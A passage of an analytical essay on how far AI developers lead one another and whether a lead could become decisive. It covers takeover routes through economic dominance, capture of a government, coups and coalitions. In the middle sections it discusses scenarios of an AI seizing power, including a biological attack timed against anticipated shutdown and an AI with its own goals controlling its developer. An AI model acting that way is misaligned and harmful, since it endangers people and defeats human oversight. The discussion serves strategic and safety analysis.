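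In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch treated each day's best Chinese model as level with an American model if their scores were within one point. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The gap had narrowed somewhat by spring. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed the level that Epoch's May scores gave Kimi.

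Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months and open-weight models by half that, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The open-weight lag is shorter partly because it includes American models such as Llama 3.1, and partly because Epoch used a more generous rule for deciding that an open-weight model had caught up.

Two government testing bodies arrived at similar figures. CAISI, the US centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months.

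Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla calculated a doubling time of 3.9 months for the horizons of open models and 5.5 months for those of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That forecast depends heavily on the 5.5-month figure. METR found a doubling time of about four months for the best public models on its original tasks, which would make the two rates almost equal.

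The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dates from 3 December and uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. An American developer that relied on domestic open-weight models would be about three months further behind than one willing to use Chinese models.

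### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI put it eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, put it only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag it recorded, because the model matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model from February, on the Artificial Analysis index. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared models by when they passed set thresholds on each test. A commenter calculated that on one test DeepSeek V4 Pro could count as either five months behind or eight to nine, depending on which older models it was paired with, and the post's author agreed.

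The same post used eight tests with private questions and nine with public ones. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, and Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The private results are therefore probably more accurate, though they come from only eight tests.

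Developers' own benchmark tables are even less reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, but Artificial Analysis ranked it below Sol.

Favourable test conditions also raise leading companies' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns in unfamiliar settings, but only 62.7% without OpenAI's own supporting software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That 37.2-point difference is larger than most gaps between rival companies.

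The date of a comparison matters because developers release models at intervals. If a follower releases a model every six months, each time reaching a level that the leader passed two months before, it is two months behind on release day and eight months behind just before the next release, even though neither developer's pace has changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days of its December lag are the time that had passed since then. Estimates of the lag that use only release days, as some of Raschka's do, will therefore be shorter than averages over every day.

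Because the gap changes in steps, its trend also depends on the starting date. On yaroslavvb's chart, the open-weight lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures in which the gap also fell to almost nothing by February 2025, then widened to 3.3 percentage points. Moving the start of the trend by one month, from V3 to R1, can therefore change the result from followers catching up to followers falling behind.

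Revisions to the indexes can create a trend by themselves. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2, scoring 47 to its 65, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between, so the apparent sixfold increase in the gap does not measure progress. The version it used for GPT-6 Astra included general science questions and a banking task, while the version described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes new tests of automation and office work. Some of the new tests penalize particular weaknesses of Chinese models, such as a tendency to make things up. The models already had these weaknesses in July, but the older index gave them less weight.

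Epoch's index shifts too, because Epoch recalculates all its scores when it adds new results. In the earlier scores, published with its comparison of Chinese and American models, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0, so Google would have kept the lead after GPT-5.2 came out. In the May 2026 scores, OpenAI was ahead by less than a point. With the earlier scores, OpenAI would have led for about 70% of the 306 days instead of 88%.

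The Progress Index avoids some of these problems by using a common scale. Raschka used it to find release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these lags did not lengthen over the period.

The evidence for a recent setback is stronger for some Chinese developers than for Chinese developers in general. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better, so the GLM estimate does not show how far behind China's best developer is. The restrictions on chips and distillation have also not had time to have their full effect.

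In December, Qian complained in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans kept describing China as catching up, although its models had consistently trailed in evaluations for a year. A follower whose lag stays constant still keeps releasing better models, so its steady progress is easy to mistake for catching up.

### Leads in revenue, valuation and compute

Anthropic had a clearer lead in revenue than in capability. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, and that both were growing by roughly 50% a quarter. At that rate OpenAI would need about four months to reach $17 billion a quarter, and longer if its growth slowed. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounting differs.

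Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 1 December its shares had risen from $83 to more than $110, implying a valuation of almost $2 trillion. OpenAI had last sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors. These valuations reflect what investors expect each company to earn. Anthropic's rose by about a third within two weeks, with no comparable change in its position on the indexes.

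Market shares also depend on which customers one counts. Pejic cites an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on building language models into their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Google's share looks small partly because it sells much of its AI as part of other products. OpenAI's ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, though its lead is shrinking. Mint reported in October that Anthropic had taken the lead earlier in the year, when demand for its coding tool caused frequent outages, but that OpenAI was close behind again by some measures.

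The most used models can also differ from those that earn the most revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were open-weight. But closed models had earned 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Followers can therefore gain many users while the leaders keep most of the revenue that funds the next generation of models.

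Compute is harder to compare because the leading companies seldom publish how much they use for research. Google has an advantage because it designs its own chips and runs its own cloud business. Pejic expects this to turn the race into a contest between Google and Anthropic, arguing that more money often leads directly to better models.

Epoch's estimates for individual models suggest a looser connection. They imply that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about seven and a half times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored 147.4, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute and reached 148.2 about six months after GPT-5. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for training compute to be a good guide to who is ahead. Training is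 also only one use of compute.

The commercial figures are therefore a poor measure of capability. They are a better guide to what a company will be able to afford next year, though still an imperfect one, because investors can make up for missing revenue.

### What public scores leave out

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and the company's partners were using the model before its public release. OpenAI led Epoch's index during those weeks, and Anthropic did not take the lead until June. Anthropic may have been ahead for months before the public scores reflected it, at least in cybersecurity.

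OpenAI has also held models back. It abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know what unreleased models every leading company has. If two companies are level in public, but the first has an internal model four months ahead of its released one and the second has an internal model one month ahead, the first actually leads by three months. If both hold models back for the same length of time, the public comparison is about right. METR's October assessment covered unreleased models at Anthropic, but METR did not publish a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

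The public record suggests that no developer's lead had already been widening for years. No company stayed ahead on every major index through 2026, and the followers' lag has varied without steadily growing. But nearly all of this data comes from when people did most AI research. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude began to lead a substantial share of the company's research only after February 2026, so only the last few months of data could show whether automated research affects the gaps between companies. If a developer's internal models were now four months ahead of its rivals', its lead would be longer than any on Epoch's index since early 2025, but no public index would show it.

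## When a lead becomes decisive

The owner of a better AI model gains power over others only by turning the model into something they can't resist or can't do without, such as most of the world's output, superior weapons or control of a government. That takes time, so a lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough.

Nobody knows how much power would make a lead decisive. One reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested half of world output as an upper limit, because an AI that controlled more than that could probably win by ordinary military force, and subtler methods would need less. Kokotajlo had become less interested in complete domination than in a "point of no return", after which it is too late for anyone else to change the outcome. That point could come well before the leader looks dominant.

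### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's post for Forethought describes how a country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. When growth accelerates, the largest economy becomes larger relative to its rivals even if its lead in years stays the same. In Davidson's example, a country produces 50% more than its rival, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% annual growth. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

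Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, output could eventually double within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and he considers several objections that apply even if it does.

Countries that trade extensively grow as a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

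Davidson thinks the United States alone could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72% of the total. The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share. An alliance might also reach a majority. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so losing any one member would end the majority. Davidson also considers whether such a bloc would set a precedent for its members to break away.

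A narrow majority would also take a long time to become overwhelming. Under the growth law used earlier for two developers, a bloc that starts with 55% of world output has 76% once its output has grown tenfold, and reaches 99% only after growing about 440-fold. By then the rest of the world is more than five times as rich as at the start.

Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmakers, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. A country that produced most of the world's output would still do so, and it could threaten to end trade to negotiate better terms. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that dominance may seem worth a few weeks of slower growth.

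The delay would be that short only if output were already doubling every week or two. If it doubled once a year, a country would need 19 months to recover from a threefold loss. Both sides would also have to lose the same share of their output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost half, the two sides would end up with equal output.

Davidson takes the objection from diffusion more seriously than either of these. AI can do scientific and managerial work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside whichever country leads. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, so the first advanced robots would work in Germany and build the next generation there. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid sales that make American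 companies richer.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would be most likely to try this, by extending their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

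A leader's dominance might still be temporary, because others could catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of those resources, which would preserve its lead without increasing it.

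### One company against the world's factories

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. To get one, it might automate its research before anyone else, use the resulting burst of progress to attract investment, and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. If this worked, it would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality.

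The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning factories, machines, buildings and other equipment. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times annual output. The company could not buy that much, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson supposes it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion at the end.

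Both assumptions are generous. $1 trillion is about fifteen years of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. Nine months is much longer than the longest recent lead on Epoch AI's index, which was 103 days. The table shows how quickly the developer's capital would have to double to exceed $400 trillion before the monopoly ended, assuming that nobody else's capital grows.

| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Doubling time, 103-day monopoly | Doubling time, nine-month monopoly | Doubling time, two-year monopoly |
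|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | 12.0 | 9 days | 23 days | 61 days |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 12 days | 32 days | 84 days |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 19 days | 51 days | 137 days |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do any human job. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. Even a company that began with $10 trillion and kept its monopoly for two years would need its capital to grow almost three times as fast to pass $400 trillion in that time. Davidson called the outcome plausible but unlikely.

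He later added a note that made it somewhat more plausible. He had based his estimate on the first AI that matches people, but decided he should have used the AI that exists after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI researchers rapidly improve AI software. More capable AI could design machines that multiply faster, though the note gave no new doubling time. This correction helps the company less in a soft takeoff, because the longer the software takes to improve, the longer the company has to keep its monopoly before the best machines arrive.

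A monopoly would be hard to maintain in a soft takeoff. A rival six months behind still has very good AI, and it can offer that AI to every manufacturer that doesn't want to depend on the leader. In his 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson gave ASML as an example of a company that could wait and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its suppliers. Davidson answered that even this would take the leader many months.

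### Gaining control of a government

A company that controlled a government would not need factories or an army of its own. Kokotajlo expected it to gain that control by lobbying rather than war. In the same exchange with Davidson, he said this might begin with the company persuading the government to merge the country's AI projects to beat China. The fine print would put the company's managers in charge or assign most of the combined compute to the company's AIs.

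Davidson's monopolist would also have to fight antitrust cases, warn officials that disrupting its business would damage the economy, and make the government rely on its services. Davidson suggests that a small group could go further and stage a coup, using obedient AIs to run the government and the wider economy. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but if AIs did their work, fewer people could refuse.

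There is some evidence that AI can be persuasive enough to matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues that found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans. But the leader would need more than persuasive arguments to gain control, because officials also respond to voters, donors, courts and their own ambitions, and rival companies would be lobbying them with AI almost as good as the leader's.

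So far, even the leading companies acting together have not been able to set American policy. They backed a slowdown in September 2026, and President Trump opposed it. Kokotajlo's route is still possible, because a more capable AI might find better methods, and a company might more easily get things that officials already want. Money and protection from Chinese competition are easier requests than a slowdown. Political capture therefore seems more plausible through a gradual exchange of favours than through exceptional persuasion, and it would be hard to say when influence had become control.

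### A small edge in the right skill

In 2016 the researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the debate had focused too much on the speed of takeoff. A hard takeoff would make an AI vastly better than people at everything, so nobody had to ask which abilities it needed to gain a decisive advantage. Sotala asked which skills would be enough and how good the AI would have to be at each.

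Sotala's example is an AI that becomes better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, and is also moderately good at logistics and production. It could devastate human society, then rebuild with factories it had bought legally. Its general intelligence would not need to be much higher than people's. He thought a fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, especially if attack is easier than defence. Attack may be easier because a defender has to stop every attempt.

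Sotala also described two constraints on such an AI. It must be able to rebuild after an attack, so it can't destroy the power stations it runs on unless it can replace them. It must also spare whatever it values, so an AI that wanted to make living people happy would need a subtler plan, and therefore greater abilities, than one that did not care about people. These constraints might not hold if the AI expected people to shut it down, since it might then attack before it was sure it could survive on its own.

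In this scenario the AI gains its abilities gradually but uses them suddenly. A reader of Sotala's post added a version without an attack, in which AIs slowly become better than people at more and more jobs and come to dominate the economy. This version fits a soft takeoff more closely, but AIs in general gain power, and a single leader does so only if it controls most of them.

Sotala's argument works best when an AI itself holds the lead, because a plague would also kill the employees of the company that released it. If a small edge is enough, the argument also applies to followers. A follower that trails the leader by six months would acquire the same dangerous skill six months later, unless the leader had stopped it or defences had improved by then. A lead of a few weeks might be enough for an attack that takes days, but even two years might be too short for a plan that requires a large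 industrial base.

### Opponents who are almost as strong

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first developer of human-level AI would dominate anyone. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to assume that some level gives power over everyone below it, even those just one level behind. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. AI at level 30 might defeat opponents whose AI is at level 15 but not those at level 29.

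This protects followers less as progress speeds up, because the same lag then covers more levels. If progress became five times faster and the lag in months did not change, a follower three levels behind would be fifteen behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise that fast algorithmic progress could open a gap this large. So their argument is strong early in a soft takeoff and weakens later, unless faster diffusion shortens the lag as progress accelerates.

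They also draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe about earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Better AI can design a better drone in an afternoon, but factories still have to make a million of them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Davidson's company faces the same obstacle. If factories and machines take about a year to double, a leader six months ahead can't build many weapons before its rivals have equally good designs. The objection applies less to cyberattacks or biological weapons, which need little industry.

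Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, and economic growth alone would not remove it. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that AI could not give anyone a decisive military advantage unless it made a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a reliable missile defence. But according to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

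Katzke and Futerman also think that gradual progress gives other states time to keep up or interfere. Rivals could steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level is supposed to withstand a determined effort by a powerful state. Most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3. States could also sabotage or bomb data centres. Attacking a nuclear power this way would be extremely dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would take the risk while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction. Governments that waited until the danger was obvious might find the leader much better defended.

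Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion could make the AI's owners lose control of it. In that case no human group would hold a decisive advantage, though the AI itself might. This risk is a good reason for a government not to race. They don't regard any of their arguments as conclusive.

### What a government did to the leading model

Christiano expected a company that came to dominate the economy to have its assets confiscated before it could take anyone else's. The United States government has already acted quickly against a leading developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

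The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company disagreed with the decision but was complying.

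The government's legal position was uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. One expert said the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Other experts pointed out that customers use AI models remotely, which export rules don't cover. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found that export law fit poorly, partly because the administration had rescinded a rule that would have covered model weights.

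Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the government responded by ordering agencies to cut ties with the company and labelling it a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic filed two lawsuits. But Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, despite the doubts about its legality. A government can easily punish a company that has offices, employees and data centres in its country.

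The company got its models back through negotiation. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and on 1 July it restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return, it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. According to Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, more than 100 of these had regained access before the public regained access to Fable.

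OpenAI faced similar treatment two weeks after Anthropic. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

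These events are good evidence that a government can quickly stop a company from selling its best model, but weaker evidence that it would stop a company from pulling ahead. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. He did not object to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A company that widened its lead without a security scare might not provoke any response, particularly if it used its best models only internally.

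### Whether the state ends the lead or takes it over

The June order did not end Anthropic's lead. The company kept its model weights, its chips and most of its staff's access to the models. Its revenue was higher in July than in May, and by October it had several stronger, unreleased models.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi quotes Andrew Curran's comment that such access rules slow only the release of models, not their development. Curran expected the gap between public and internal models to keep growing, while Chinese developers, which he put about nine months behind, caught up with the models Americans could buy. If every American release came two months later, Chinese models would be seven months behind the public ones but still nine months behind the internal ones. They might then fall further behind, because they would have less recent models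 to learn from.

A government could end a company's lead by halting the company's research or making it share its discoveries with rivals. A government that fears a foreign competitor has little reason to do either, though sharing only among domestic companies would preserve the country's lead. Nationalising the company would preserve its technology and lead, and put both under state control.

A state would be better placed than a company to make the lead decisive. The June order barred every foreigner from the country's best AI in a single evening, although Davidson thought a government would find it hard to stop its companies from selling their technology abroad. The order lasted only nineteen days, and the government then let Fable 5 return to sale worldwide, which suggests that the commercial and diplomatic harm was hard to bear. The restrictions on Mythos 5 lasted longer. In October,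 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the secret framework allowed companies to share models with other governments.

State power is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a company would rule the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a gradually widening lead could become decisive under someone else's control. Nationalisation would shift the danger from the company's executives to government officials. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a state's superintelligence would also gain unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain.

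A government seizure of the company could be worse if the AI had goals of its own. In Kokotajlo's scenario, an AI that controls its developer still has to gain control of the government. The government would complete that step for the AI by using the company's models in the army and the civil service.

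## Whether trailing developers would form a coalition

A leader's rivals could also form a coalition against it without waiting for a government to act. Many people who expect a soft takeoff assume they would. The coalition would need to achieve different things depending on how it tried to restrain the leader.

In a pooling coalition, trailing developers combine their compute, staff or research to match the leader. Because they start from behind, they have to advance faster than the leader. They also have to keep their results from leaking to the leader.

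A denial coalition slows the leader by withholding something it needs, such as chips, electricity, customers or published research. Trailing developers can rarely do this alone, because they don't own the chip factories or the power stations. They need suppliers or governments to join them, and one large supplier that keeps selling to the leader may defeat the coalition. But if only one company makes something essential, as ASML does with its chipmaking machines, the coalition may need little more than that company.

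A restraint pact limits how fast its members advance. It usually includes the leader, who must therefore gain something worth more than a growing lead, such as a lower risk that somebody builds an AI nobody can control. The pact also has to include every developer that could overtake the others while they hold back, and members need a way to check each other's compliance. A pool might make such a pact easier to reach, because a leader that expects its rivals to overtake it has more to gain from restraint.

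A trailing developer can also respond on its own. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, distinguishes "internal balancing", in which a state builds up its own strength, from "external balancing", in which it forms alliances. For an AI developer, internal balancing means raising money for a bigger data centre. The developer can do that without a rival's agreement, so it will probably try that first.

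### Whether a coalition would be one more dominant project

Kokotajlo's 2019 post opened with the claim that coalitions would counterbalance the front-runner and returned to it at the end as an objection. The objection was that if one industrial country had kept all its secrets, the others could have united and shut it out of the technology they shared.

He answered that sharing research would be harder for AI developers than trading freely or maintaining an embargo is for countries, because he thought AI progress depends largely on a few talented people. If it depends mostly on compute, as Christiano thought, sharing should be much easier, since one company can rent its data centres to another. If both are partly right, a coalition could combine its chips fairly quickly but would need much longer to get its researchers to trust one another.

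Kokotajlo also argued that a successful coalition is just another project. If the companies trailing the leader merged and overtook it, a single project would still have a decisive advantage. He considered whether the whole world economy was already such a project and answered "Well, maybe", but thought the comparison was strained. Almost everyone is part of the world economy, whereas a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI.

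He disputes that power would be widely shared afterwards, but not the claim he was answering, that rivals would restrain the front-runner. His objection therefore matters a great deal to someone who worries about concentrated power in general, and much less to someone who fears one particular leader. It also depends on how the coalition works, because companies that exchange research but keep their own models and boards can still check one another, while companies that merge completely cannot.

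In the comments on the post, Christiano asked why a coalition would be controlled by so few people and be so hard to form, unlike the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that unless the coalition shut the leader out, the leader would use the coalition's discoveries while hoarding its own. Shutting it out would require an almost universal embargo on the members' innovations, and a group with enough political power to enforce that could annex the leader or close it down instead. A weaker group would have to rely on secrecy, which he thought would leave a few chief executives and boards in control.

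Christiano wondered why the leader would be able to spy on the others if they couldn't spy on the leader. Kokotajlo thought that one company could, with difficulty, keep its secrets from the rest of the economy, but that the rest of the economy contains so many people that some will leak or sell secrets to that company.

The argument from size is strong against a coalition that covers much of the world, but weaker against one made up of a handful of companies. The leading American developers already hide most of their methods from one another, and a coalition would only have to extend that secrecy to all its members. A developer that publishes its models' weights, as many of the best Chinese developers do, would have to stop when it joined, because otherwise the leader could download whatever the coalition had put into the model.

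Another commenter expected coalitions to look different from today's economy even if nobody planned it. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a few companies such as Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker TSMC might grow far more than the rest. A single board member could then have more control over the future than any board member has now.

### What pooling would gain

Suppose the leader has 40% of all compute and four rivals have 15% each. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. Each rival has 0.375 times the leader's compute, so alone it advances at 0.61 times the leader's pace. If the four pooled their compute, they would have 1.5 times the leader's and advance at 1.22 times its pace.

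A real pool would lose some of its compute to incompatible software, duplicated experiments and disputes about priorities. If it loses a third, it has as much usable compute as the leader, and its pace falls to 1.0.

| Pool | Share of compute | Pace if nothing is wasted | Pace if a third is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 30% | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Three rivals | 45% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| Four rivals | 60% | 1.22 | 1.00 |
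| Three rivals, after the fourth joins the leader | 45% | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The square root is an assumption, but the break-even point doesn't depend on it. Under any rule where speed depends on usable compute alone, a pool with as much usable compute as the leader advances at the same speed.

A pool of rivals has to advance faster than the leader to catch up. If it starts six months behind and advances at 1.22 times the leader's pace, it draws level after about 27 months. Negotiations add to the delay, because each rival on its own falls almost 0.4 months further behind for every month of talks. After a year of talks, the pool would start 10.7 months behind and draw level almost five years after the talks began. These estimates leave out anything the rivals copy from the leader, which would shorten the time, and any speed-up from having better AI, which would help the leader first.

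The example can also account for Kokotajlo's worry about free-riding. Suppose a share *s* of the pool's research leaks to the leader, all of it new to the leader, and nothing leaks the other way. The leader's pace then rises from 1 to 1 + 1.22*s*, so the pool remains faster only if less than about 18% of its research leaks. Leaks would do the pool little harm while it was well behind and mostly rediscovering what the leader already knew, and the most harm when it was about to overtake.

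The rivals might do better to share results without merging. If each kept its own data centres, worked on different problems and shared all its findings, the four together could in principle progress about 2.45 times as fast as the leader (4 × 0.61), twice the pace of the merged pool. If they all worked on the same problems, sharing would gain them nothing and they would stay at 0.61 times the leader's pace.

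The upper figure is surely too high. If dividing researchers into separate teams avoided that much wasted effort, the leader would presumably have divided its own staff that way already. Some experiments also need more compute than any one rival has. Still, the rivals could get much of the benefit of pooling by agreeing on who works on what, which would take less negotiation than a merger.

### Why rivals might not join

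In a soft takeoff, no event marks the time for rivals to act. A month of delay looks harmless, but in the example each month of talks takes 1.7 months to make up.

The trailing developers may not know whom to unite against. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index in May 2026 and Anthropic led it in June, so a coalition formed against the leader in May would have had the wrong target within weeks. By the end of the year, different companies led on different tests. A developer that expects to lead soon also has little reason to help form a coalition against leaders.

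The same uncertainty might also restrain the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extended their model of attack and defence to AI systems that don't know whether they are ahead. Such a system is less likely to attack, because its attack may fail and a stronger system may strike first. It has more reason to prepare a defence, since a system that is attacked without one loses everything.

In their model, rivals can also be safer if they stay separate. A system trying to dominate has to defeat every opponent, and each additional opponent takes time and resources. For example, if it had an 80% chance against each of four rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all four would be about 41%. If the rivals merged, it would have to win only once, so merging would make them safer only if the combined project were strong enough to cut the system's chance of winning below 41%.

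Each rival may also hope that the others will stop the leader without its help. Suppose that stopping the leader is worth 100 to each of four rivals, that each loses 20 by joining the coalition, and that each member adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. A rival that stays out saves 20 and gives up an expected benefit of only 15. If all four reason this way, nobody joins. If all four joined, the chance of success would be 60%, and each would be better off by 40 than if nobody had.

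This problem is worse for a denial coalition than for a pool. A pool can refuse to share its research with companies that stay out, but a denial coalition has no similar way to pressure outsiders, and a supplier that keeps selling to the leader can raise its prices as its competitors stop. Pools can still have trouble recruiting members. If pooling wastes nothing, three of the four rivals are enough to outpace the leader, so each would prefer to be the one that stays independent. If pooling wastes a third, the pool needs all four just to keep up, and any one of them can demand large concessions for joining.

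Competition law is another obstacle. The four rivals together would have more compute than the leader, so regulators might see the pool as the bigger threat to competition. American law generally tolerates joint research among competitors more than joint refusals to deal with another company, so denial is legally riskier than pooling. A government could exempt a coalition from these rules, but a government willing to do that has already decided to restrain the leader and has quicker ways to do it.

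A rival can also side with the leader by selling itself to the leader, licensing the leader's models or supplying it with compute. Political scientists call this bandwagoning. One motive, named in the title of Randall Schweller's 1994 article *Bandwagoning for Profit*, is that the weaker party expects to share in the gains. In the pooling example, a rival that takes its compute to the leader raises the leader's share to 55%. The other three then advance at 0.90 times the leader's pace, compared with 1.06 times if the fourth had stayed neutral. The leader may therefore need to win over only one rival to outpace the others.

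### What states have done about the strongest among them

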